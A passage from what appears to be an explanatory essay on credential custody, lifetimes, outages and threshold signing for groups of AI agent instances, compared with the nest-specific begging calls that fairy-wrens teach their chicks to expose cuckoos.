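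Storing public keys instead of tokens would have solved only part of the problem, because outsiders could also write to the database and might have replaced an agent's public key with their own.

### Depending on a custodian

A custodian or credential issuer that serves many agents can also fail many at once. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's report. They did not need users' passwords because Microsoft's email service accepted the forged tokens. The board also found that Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after a major outage linked to replacing them by hand. Fear of an outage can therefore keep an old key in use longer than intended.

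Protected hardware similarly depends on its makers. In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on some servers can expose the keys used to sign attestations. Ganesan excludes physical attacks on secure hardware from his threat model and says his design's assurance ultimately depends on the attestation systems of hardware and cloud vendors.

Short-lived credentials limit theft but make agents more vulnerable to outages of the service that renews them. Suppose credentials last an hour and each instance renews its own halfway through. When the service fails, every credential has between 30 and 60 minutes left. An outage of less than 30 minutes has no effect, but after 45 minutes half the instances are no longer recognized, and after an hour none are. Doubling the lifetime doubles the length of outage that the group can tolerate, but also doubles the longest time that a thief can use a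 copied credential.

Verifiers need a rule for outages too. If a verifier can't find out whether a credential is still valid, it can turn the claimant away, which rejects true members, or let the claimant in, which also admits a thief who blocks the notices. The right choice depends on what the claimant wants to do. During an outage, it may be acceptable to let the claimant read a shared calendar but not move money.

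A custodian may revoke the wrong key or refuse a legitimate request. If an automatic monitor wrongly flags one credential in 1,000 each day, a group of 1,000 instances has about one false alarm a day. With one real theft a year, only about one alarm in 366 is for a real theft. It therefore makes sense to suspend a flagged credential while someone investigates, rather than destroy the key at once.

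A government, an employer or a criminal could force the custodian's staff to sign for an impostor or to refuse a true member. A forced signature would be mathematically valid, so the verifier could not detect the coercion by checking it. Ganesan's design does not claim to protect against a compromised login service or a person who knowingly approves harmful actions.

A group can reduce its dependence on any one custodian by splitting a key among three, so that any two must cooperate to sign. An attacker then has to break into or coerce two of them. If each custodian is unavailable 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, at least two are unavailable at the same time for about 1.6 minutes a year. Custodians that run the same software or answer to the same government may fail together much more often.

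### A different note in each nest

Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing* reports that all the chicks in a fairy-wren nest shared a begging call unique to that nest. A cuckoo chick that somehow matched one female's call would therefore be likely to beg with the wrong call in another female's nest.

Kleindorfer and colleagues (2024) recorded each female at only one nest, so their data can't show whether a female teaches the same note to her next brood, including after she deserts a cuckoo. National Geographic describes the note as varying a lot between broods, but that could just mean that different mothers use different notes.

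*Kin Signatures Learned in the Egg? (2016)* reports that the elements of a female red-backed fairy-wren's in-nest call were more similar to those of her own song than to those of other females' songs. This is an indirect hint that each female has a lasting personal sound, but the comparison covered only five females and did not follow them from brood to brood. Researchers could test this by recording marked females through several nesting attempts and comparing their B elements. If the notes a mother used with two broods were as similar as two recordings from a single incubation, she probably had not changed her note.

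The same study suggests that chicks retain part of what they heard into adulthood. Researchers compared elements from eight adult offspring's songs with seven mothers' in-nest calls. A statistical test assigned 24.5% of the elements to the correct mother-offspring pair, against 12.5% expected by chance. But the offspring's songs were even more similar to their mothers' songs than to the calls. The offspring could have learned those songs after leaving the nest, so this is weak evidence that they kept the note itself.

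Even if a female keeps the same note for life, a cuckoo that has learned it has little further use for it. The cuckoo grows up and leaves, and it has no obvious way to teach the note to its young because cuckoos don't raise them. A cuckoo in the female's next nest would have to learn the note from scratch. Someone who steals a software secret, however, can keep it for years, use it against every verifier that still accepts it, and give it to others.
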